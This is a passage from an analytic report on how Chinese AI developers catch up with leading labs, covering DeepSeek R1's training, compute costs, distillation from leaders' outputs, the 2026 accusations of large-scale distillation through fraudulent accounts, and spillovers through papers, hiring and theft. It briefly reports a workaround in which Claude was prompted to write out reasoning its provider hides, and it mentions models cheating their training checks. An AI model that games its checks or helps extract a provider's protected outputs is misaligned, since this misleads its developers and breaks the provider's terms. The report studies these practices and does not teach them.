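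2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. DeepSeek also used these 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models.
4. They finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, they added rewards from models trained to judge whether answers were helpful and harmless.

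These stages added little in mathematics. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage and ended at 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero's. They added more in other areas, such as code editing, where the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, rose from 12.2% to 53.3%.

The final training took less than 12 days of the four months. R1-Zero needed about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 needed about 80 more. Most of the work was in building V3-Base and finding the training recipe.

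### How close R1 came to o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 17 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Benchmark | Task | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
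| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1's new ability to reason through mathematics and programming problems. A program can check answers to such problems quickly, and DeepSeek had concentrated its reinforcement learning on them. R1 was behind o1 on science questions and far behind on factual recall, which depends more on what a model learns in pretraining. This helps explain why the lag is longer when measured by a broader index.

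R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 80% for o1. The exam took place after R1's training, so R1's mathematics scores were not simply the result of having seen the questions.

### What R1 cost

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. It gives a figure ten times as high for o1, 4 × 10^25, but calls this a speculative guess. The guess is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute.

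The estimate for R1 is much more reliable because anyone can roughly check it. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3-Base, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the total.

The costs that made R1 famous are much less informative. The paper puts the cost of training R1-Zero, creating the fine-tuning data and training R1 itself at $294,000, which is 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The base model cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Both figures cover only successful runs, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips by the hour. They leave out the failed methods, the trials on smaller models, the researchers' pay and the price of buying the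 chips.

DeepSeek probably owned a lot of chips. Amodei, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk that it had about 50,000 of various kinds, though DeepSeek had not confirmed this. That many chips could in principle supply R1's 147,000 chip-hours in about three hours.

The quoted prices may leave out most of what DeepSeek spent on research compute. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of research compute. If the same was true of DeepSeek, final runs costing $6.3 million would imply total research compute worth $27 million to $63 million. That is still far below the billions that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but OpenAI's spending covered a year's work on many models.

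Amodei also argued that R1 continued an existing trend. The cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, and R1 was comparable to models trained six months to a year earlier. On that trend, DeepSeek should have needed a quarter to a half of the original cost. The estimated tenfold difference in compute is larger than the trend explains, but the excess could be due to either DeepSeek's efficiency or an error in the guess about o1's compute.

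### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. If they were right, R1 would show how fast a follower can copy a leader's model, but would be weaker evidence that a follower can rebuild the method independently.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees during the *Nature* review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Guo and colleagues also state that some of these pages held many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly. They deny adding such text on purpose.

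DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial, but several facts support it. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so rivals could copy only summaries and final answers. V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, before o1's release, so any OpenAI text in its web data came from older models. Guo and colleagues also ran a version of their reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, too early for it to have learned from o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

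Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who refereed DeepSeek's paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure the company had trained its model without OpenAI's examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that the training method was good enough without them.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs to teach R1 to reason, but the evidence on whether OpenAI's older models helped in other ways is weaker. Reinforcement learning worked because V3-Base could already solve some of the problems, and AI-written solutions on the web may have contributed to that ability. Some of the 200,000 general examples in R1's third training stage also came from V3's fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek's denials about reasoning examples and web pages do not cover that data.

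### Why o3 took longer to match

DeepSeek was not unusually fast, since other developers also followed o1 quickly. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released in late 2024, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, above o1-preview's 44.6%. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, which also learned to reason by reinforcement learning, at about the same time as R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, on February 24, 2025, five weeks after R1.

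Chinese developers took longer to catch up with o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, which was announced on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025. Epoch AI scored o3 at 146.76 on the ECI. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 approached o3, according to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, but scored only 141.75 on the index. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 145.26 in July, but Chinese progress then stalled, with best scores of 145.28 in September, 145.05 in November and 144.60 in December. Kimi K2.5 ended o3's lead in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

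The contrast with o1 is partly due to how the models were measured. R1 matched o1 on selected mathematics and programming tests, while Kimi K2.5 had to pass o3 on an index of many benchmarks. The July 2025 Qwen model scored only 1.5 points below o3, well within the margin of error. If that counts as a tie, the lag was 100 days from o3's release, shorter than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. But four Chinese models in a row, from three developers, scored below o3, so there was probably a small but real gap.

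The best explanation for the rest of the difference is that o1 introduced a new idea and o3 mostly extended it. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning greatly improved any strong base model for little extra compute, and several developers already had such a model. Epoch AI considers it a much larger boost to efficiency than most other innovations. A developer could make that gain only once, and to go further it had to apply the method to more kinds of task. Guo and colleagues report that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and that it had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

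Limited compute may also have held the followers back. Epoch AI estimates that the July Qwen model and Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's November model, each took between 4 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, hardly more than R1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September, fits this explanation less well. It used perhaps three times as much compute as the July model and scored no higher, although the version Epoch AI tested did not use long reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o3 took, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead came from scale.

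DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming, but OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1's release. If OpenAI had stopped improving its models after o1-preview, it would have lost its lead in those fields by January 2025 at the latest.

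## How much of the catching up comes from training on a leader's outputs?

DeepSeek denied that R1 had copied o1's reasoning, but it and other Chinese developers have since faced much broader accusations of distillation. If followers catch up mainly through distillation, they need the leader to keep releasing better models, and they will slow down when the leader slows down. The evidence suggests that distillation saves followers a good deal of compute, especially when they enter a field where the leader is far ahead, but that they still do much of the work of catching up themselves.

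### How a student learns from a teacher

To distil a model, a developer chooses prompts that require the skill it wants, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), and collects the answers. It then throws out the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest word by word.

*PassNet* (2026) documents all four steps for the narrow task of writing code that reorganises a neural network's operations so that they run faster. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 try each of 4,476 tasks twice. They kept the 3,899 attempts that scored above a threshold and trained one of Alibaba's smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on them. Qwen's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, compared with 0.410 for frontier models. The training closed about 86% of the gap, though only on the kind of task used in training.

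The original method of distillation, from 2015, gives the student more information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it picks one. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The capital of Australia is", and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. In the original method the student sees all of these probabilities, p, and adjusts its own, q, to make this sum over all words w as small as possible:

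loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns that Canberra is right and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. If it sees only the finished text, the loss is just −log q(Canberra), and it doesn't learn how plausible the teacher found the other cities. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* calls both methods distillation, and people who talk about Chinese companies distilling Claude or GPT mean training on the text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains that companies selling access to a model over the internet don't reveal the probabilities that the original method needs. That method still works with an open-weight teacher, because anyone who downloads the model can compute its probabilities.

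A student model learns much more from a teacher's outputs when they include the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored less than 1% before training and 3% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on the written reasoning of three commercial models, it scored 52% to 55%. Because the starting score was so low, some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format the test expects. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored 11% with questions and answers alone and at most 16% with the reasoning. It also learned from summaries of the reasoning, but less than from the full version.

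Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. Followers can also work around the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

A follower can also use a stronger model without imitating its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two such uses. The stronger model can clean training data by finding errors and duplicates, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for tasks that no simple program can check, such as converting a large codebase from one programming language to another.

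### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models is one of the clearest measurements of how much training on a stronger model's outputs helps. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples contain about 4 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of the text used to pretrain V3-Base, and gives the scores below.

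| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests, with about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but fell to 34% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%. Small students therefore lose breadth of ability first. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth.

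The saving in compute also depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced pretraining compute several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on AIME 2024, just above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The larger model has only about 30 times as many parameters, so the 60,000-fold difference probably leaves out the compute used to pretrain the small model. The figure also excludes the teacher's compute and covers only competition mathematics.

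Epoch AI therefore looked for cases where a student model had kept its abilities across many tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models are, however, noticeably worse at recalling facts.

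Based on this evidence, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that distillation can probably reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold, which is roughly the compute gap between many followers and the leaders. Epoch AI calls this a weak guess. One of its cases is measured in tokens and another in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

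### Why the saving is hard to turn into months

Training the same Chinese model twice, once with the leader's outputs and once without, would directly measure how much distillation shortens the lag. CNAS points out that no outside analyst has the starting model or the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributes either. Chinese models come closer to the frontier on science and programming, which may well be easier to distil, than on abstract puzzles. But CNAS notes that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers spent their limited resources on the skills that customers pay for. Lambert also doubts that the effect of distillation will be easy to express as a time gap.

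A rough calculation can illustrate the scale, though it doesn't estimate any real company's position. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, and use Amodei's figure that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. If the follower lost access to every teacher model and its supply of compute stayed the same, better methods would take 12 × ln 3 / ln 4 months, or about nine and a half, to make up the loss.

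Losing the teachers would probably set followers back a good deal less than calculated. Most followers are adding chips as well as improving their methods, and they can replace some of the lost outputs with solutions written by people. The calculation also applies the saving to all of training, which is doubtful now that reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability.

### What the follower still has to do

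In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. According to Lambert, generating those attempts is the largest part of the cost, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute. A follower therefore needs chips, engineers and a supply of tasks of its own, even if it has a perfect teacher model.

Distillation gives a developer a better start at this stage. Reinforcement learning works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and worked solutions from a stronger model can bring more problems within its reach. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects the benefit to be greatest when a developer moves into a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which American companies are far ahead. Even there, after the first round of fine-tuning, the developer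 would still face a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that getting training started rarely holds developers back. They struggle more with building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating the checks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked solutions, so a developer that lost access to teacher models could begin the same way, or could have its model attempt each problem many times and train on the few successes. Both methods work, though less efficiently than distillation.

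The teacher's outputs may also be replaceable. American companies pay specialists in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down how they did it. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese companies use Claude or GPT instead because it is much cheaper, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the work. CNAS, by contrast, sees the relative weakness of China's industry for expert data and reinforcement learning tasks as a sign that Chinese companies depend on distillation. Both could be right over different periods, since such an industry would take time to build.

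Followers can also benefit from the leader's spending on training tasks without using its models. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks packaged with the software and checks a model needs to practise them. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), fast followers often buy these environments later at a steep discount. They could still do so if distillation were blocked.

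Lambert concludes that distillation has come to account for a smaller share of what a model gains after pretraining as companies have expanded reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, which targeted programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered similar skills, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had about 150,000, and in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers or to write politically safe replies to questions that China censors. Anthropic said it used internet addresses, payment patterns and other data to trace the accounts, in some cases to named researchers.

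Lambert estimates that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming each was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 contained about 20 billion tokens. The exchanges contained enough data to meaningfully improve a model, but almost all of it went to MiniMax and Moonshot, and Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. The amount of data is also only a rough guide to its effect, because training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes another model worse, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand.

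Another case followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, well above the total for the other three companies combined.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest claim in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai, described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and said it had made development significantly faster and cheaper.

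The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but the reasons they give for calling distillation the core are the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much effort the companies put into collecting outputs, not how much the outputs improved their models. CNAS argues more convincingly from the same facts that competitive companies with good engineers would be unlikely to spend so much on something that didn't help. But if distillation is cheap, it is worth using even when it saves only a little time, so this argument cannot show that distillation is essential.

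The advisory accuses DeepSeek of using American models to generate training data for R1, which contradicts what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees. But its list of models whose outputs were allegedly used to train R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, both released after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the outputs of those two models cannot explain how the original R1 matched o1.

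The advisory also states that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's general release, so Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it. The data could still help Moonshot's later models.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes tests in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest that the training data included text from Claude and OpenAI's models, but the developers may have collected it unintentionally, since a good deal of AI-written text is on the public web.

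### How China replied

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

Chinese officials had given a fuller answer in private when American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

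The defence is accurate but incomplete. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones, and the accounts Anthropic described were fraudulent.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, some of which openly described the practice. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

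Reuters' sources disagreed about how much of the catching up distillation explains. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The American view helps the case for export controls on chips, because it implies that Chinese companies could not have come so close on their own. The Chinese developers would prefer credit for their own research.

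The published evidence fits the second account better. A several-fold saving matters, but it is too small to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The White House had been more cautious in April, when it wrote in a memo quoted by Defense One (2026) that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

### If the leader pauses, or keeps its best model back

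Lifland and colleagues expected Chinese companies to slow down along with American ones, partly because they would have weaker American models to distil from. How much they would slow down for this reason depends on what the leader stops doing.

If a leader pauses training but keeps selling its current model, followers can continue training on that model's outputs. The returns diminish as they approach the level of the paused model, because a model gains little from answers it could have written itself. A six-week pause would hardly slow a follower that is several months behind, but in a pause longer than its lag, it would run out of things to copy and have to rely on its own research.

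However, a model trained on a teacher's outputs can surpass the teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, the middle model in Anthropic's range, was for a time better than the larger Opus, and he largely credits good distillation from Opus. A follower that has caught up by imitation can use reinforcement learning to go further, as the leader did.

A release hold has a different effect, because the leader keeps improving while its followers can't train on its newest model's outputs. Followers do seem to value access to the newest model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Lambert reports that the teams behind the leading open collections of reasoning examples have struggled to switch to the strongest available teacher models, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher. If that is also true of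 Chinese developers, a hold on one model sets them back less than MiniMax's quick switch suggests.

The larger weakness of a hold is that followers can train on another company's outputs instead. A company that holds back alone denies them only the difference between its best model and the best one still on sale. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days of its release, that difference was close to zero. Followers also appear willing to switch. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's, though Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

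Developers can also train on the outputs of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability from an American model, the others can distil it from that developer. A hold that began after the first extraction would therefore not keep the ability from the rest.

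If all the leading companies held back their best models together, or governments required them to, followers would have no equally good substitute. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* considers roughly this case and predicts only a temporary setback. Independent companies would suffer most, because the large technology groups have their own data, such as ByteDance's video and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices.

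Companies can also restrict distillation without holding a model back. They can hide its reasoning, check customers' identities and look for thousands of similar prompts spread across many accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell other developers access to their best models, and doubts any leading company will give up that business soon.

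## How much do published methods and hired researchers help followers?

Training on a leader's outputs gives a follower data, but the follower also needs methods for building and training a model. It can learn these from papers, released models, new employees, conversation or theft. It can also learn a good deal just from the news that a rival's approach worked. The evidence suggests that such news can save a well-funded developer months, while published details save it weeks. The time saved by hiring a researcher is much harder to measure.

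### How GPT-3 spread

The most detailed history of this process is Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. It covers OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, though it didn't publish a paper about it until December 2021. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded only after 23 months, with OPT-175B. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also tried but fell short.

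DeepMind and Google were faster because they already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million in compute, including experiments, and OPT-175B only $6 million. Chips had improved in the meantime, and other developers had released findings and software. For example, OpenAI kept its training code private, but Meta was able to use Nvidia's public code for training large models.

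*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Published details mattered less. Disclosing all the settings of a training run saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

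These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the DeepMind figure is especially uncertain. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

Some of this history no longer applies. All the developers in the study published their models' designs and training settings, whereas OpenAI did not reveal how it trained o1. Catching up also costs more now. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in compute, while Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024. Compute is therefore probably an even larger obstacle now.

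### What the news alone is worth

Epoch AI compares the effect of such news to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after Roger Bannister did. Its main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, came out on July 15, 2021, the same day that DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's exact architecture and training methods.

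RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute, so the missing details may not explain the whole difference. An academic team could hardly get this close to a frontier language model today, because even DeepSeek's R1, which was cheap to train by the standards of its time, took nearly 3,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold.

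Larger companies can react faster. Epoch AI heard that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. This is hearsay, but it would be consistent with Anthropic releasing its first model with long reasoning more than five months after o1-preview, since a working experiment needs much more work to become a finished product.

News helps rivals less when they already know what to do but lack the means to do it. This is probably partly why Chinese developers took much longer to match o3 than o1.

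### Papers and released weights

Much of the published work now comes from followers. DeepSeek published R1's training recipe, and anyone who downloads a model can also learn something about how its developer built it. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes Chinese companies building on one another's published work, which lets good methods spread quickly among them. Outside researchers add to this by experimenting on the most popular open-weight models, formerly Meta's Llama and now Alibaba's Qwen.

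*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the value of shared methods by comparing 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It fits an equation that relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Any improvement common to all developers between periods counts as shared progress. Over those two and a half years, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

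Individual developers also had lasting advantages, which explained 14% to 18% of the differences between models. Rivals had evidently not copied everything, although these advantages include data and engineering skill as well as secret methods. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Copied methods therefore seem more useful for matching older models with little compute than for reaching the current frontier. But the equation measures compute by model size and amount of training text, so it probably misses much of what reinforcement learning contributed.

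### Hired researchers and talk

Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Anthropic is the clearest case, since its founders came from OpenAI and some had helped build GPT-3. But leaders can also hire researchers from followers, and they can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

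*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most people from AI jobs accounted for 56% of such hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Newcomers could still become central to this network. In the United States, about 27% of its most central firms lost that position each year, compared with 10% in the network for other jobs.

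This is only indirect evidence about frontier developers. The data include banks and retailers and end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They also leave out moves between regions, so they don't measure how many people took knowledge from American companies to Chinese ones. Hiring probably helps a leader's American rivals most, because they can match its salaries and are often in the same city.

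Researchers also share what they know without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explained that engineers at competing firms do this because much of what they need to know is too specialised to appear in print, and working it out again is slow and expensive. Lambert writes that in Silicon Valley it is accepted that researchers discuss their models' technical secrets with friends after work. Rumours can also reach the public. A journalist described what seems to have been DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, 11 months before OpenAI announced it.

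Information also leaked steadily in older industries. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They learned within about a year how the finished product or process worked in detail.

In an earlier study of 48 new products, which Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much, but the figures varied widely. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had experience that wasn't described in its patents.

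These averages come from industries such as chemicals and machinery, so they can't predict lags in AI, but they are useful for comparison. If a leader takes 12 months from its first research on a model to release, a follower that starts on release day would need 8.4 months at Mansfield's average. Many measured lags in AI are shorter, which suggests that followers copy faster than manufacturers did or start before the leader's release. An early start probably explains at least part of the difference, since DeepMind had one with GPT-3 and DeepSeek probably had one with o1.

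### Theft

Theft could close a gap much faster than imitation, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model at once, without any research. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues assessed this risk in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, lists 38 distinct kinds of attack and five levels of protection.

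Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in documents, code and the memories of its staff. The 20 experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considered people a greater risk than computer systems. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to give away in a casual conversation. A stolen method can improve every later model a follower builds, but only if the follower has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Methods also lose their value, some after a few weeks and others after years.

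Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that leading developers are not on course to protect themselves against a state, and that a lead is largely an illusion if a rival can steal it overnight. On this view, slowing down gives developers time to improve security. The strictest protection would itself slow them, because it restricts travel, remote work and contact between teams. It is unclear how much theft has helped rivals catch up so far. Cottier left theft out of the 2022 study because it didn't seem to have played a part.

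### Do spillovers help the leader as much?

Epoch AI doubts that spillovers do much to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Leaders also hire from followers and can copy them, especially those that publish their weights. If both sides become equally more efficient, the tenfold gap remains. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models.

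An invented example can test the first part of this argument. Suppose the leader knows ten useful methods that the follower doesn't, the follower knows two that the leader doesn't, and each method makes training 20% more efficient. The leader is eight methods ahead, so its training is 1.2^8, or about 4.3, times as efficient as the follower's. If each then learns half of the methods that only the other knows, the follower gains five and the leader gains one. The leader is then four methods ahead, and its training is 1.2^4, or about 2.1, times as efficient.

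In general, if the leader has a methods of its own, the follower has b, and each learns a share s of the other's, then

remaining lead = (1 − s) × (a − b)

An equal two-way exchange therefore favours the developer that is behind, because it has more to learn. But if the follower publishes everything and the leader keeps most of its work secret, the leader might learn both of the follower's methods while the follower learns only two of the leader's ten. Each side gains two, so the leader stays eight ahead. This unequal exchange is closer to the current situation, in which Chinese developers publish much more than American leaders do.

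A complete exchange would make the two sides' methods equal, but the follower would still have a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds, even though a two-way flow can help the follower more.

Epoch AI also points out that followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If these companies could learn enough from other developers to replace their own research, they could skip most of those experiments.

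Followers' spending on research shows that spillovers don't replace it, but not that spillovers are weak. Followers need experiments partly to copy others' work. Mansfield reported that firms with large research budgets adopted technology developed elsewhere more quickly, because their own research helped them judge and adapt it. The amounts spent matter as well as the shares. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's experiments cost about $110 million over a year, roughly a fortieth of what OpenAI's cost in 2024. MiniMax was building weaker models and fewer products, so spillovers explain only an unknown part of that difference.

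### When leaders publish less, or stop

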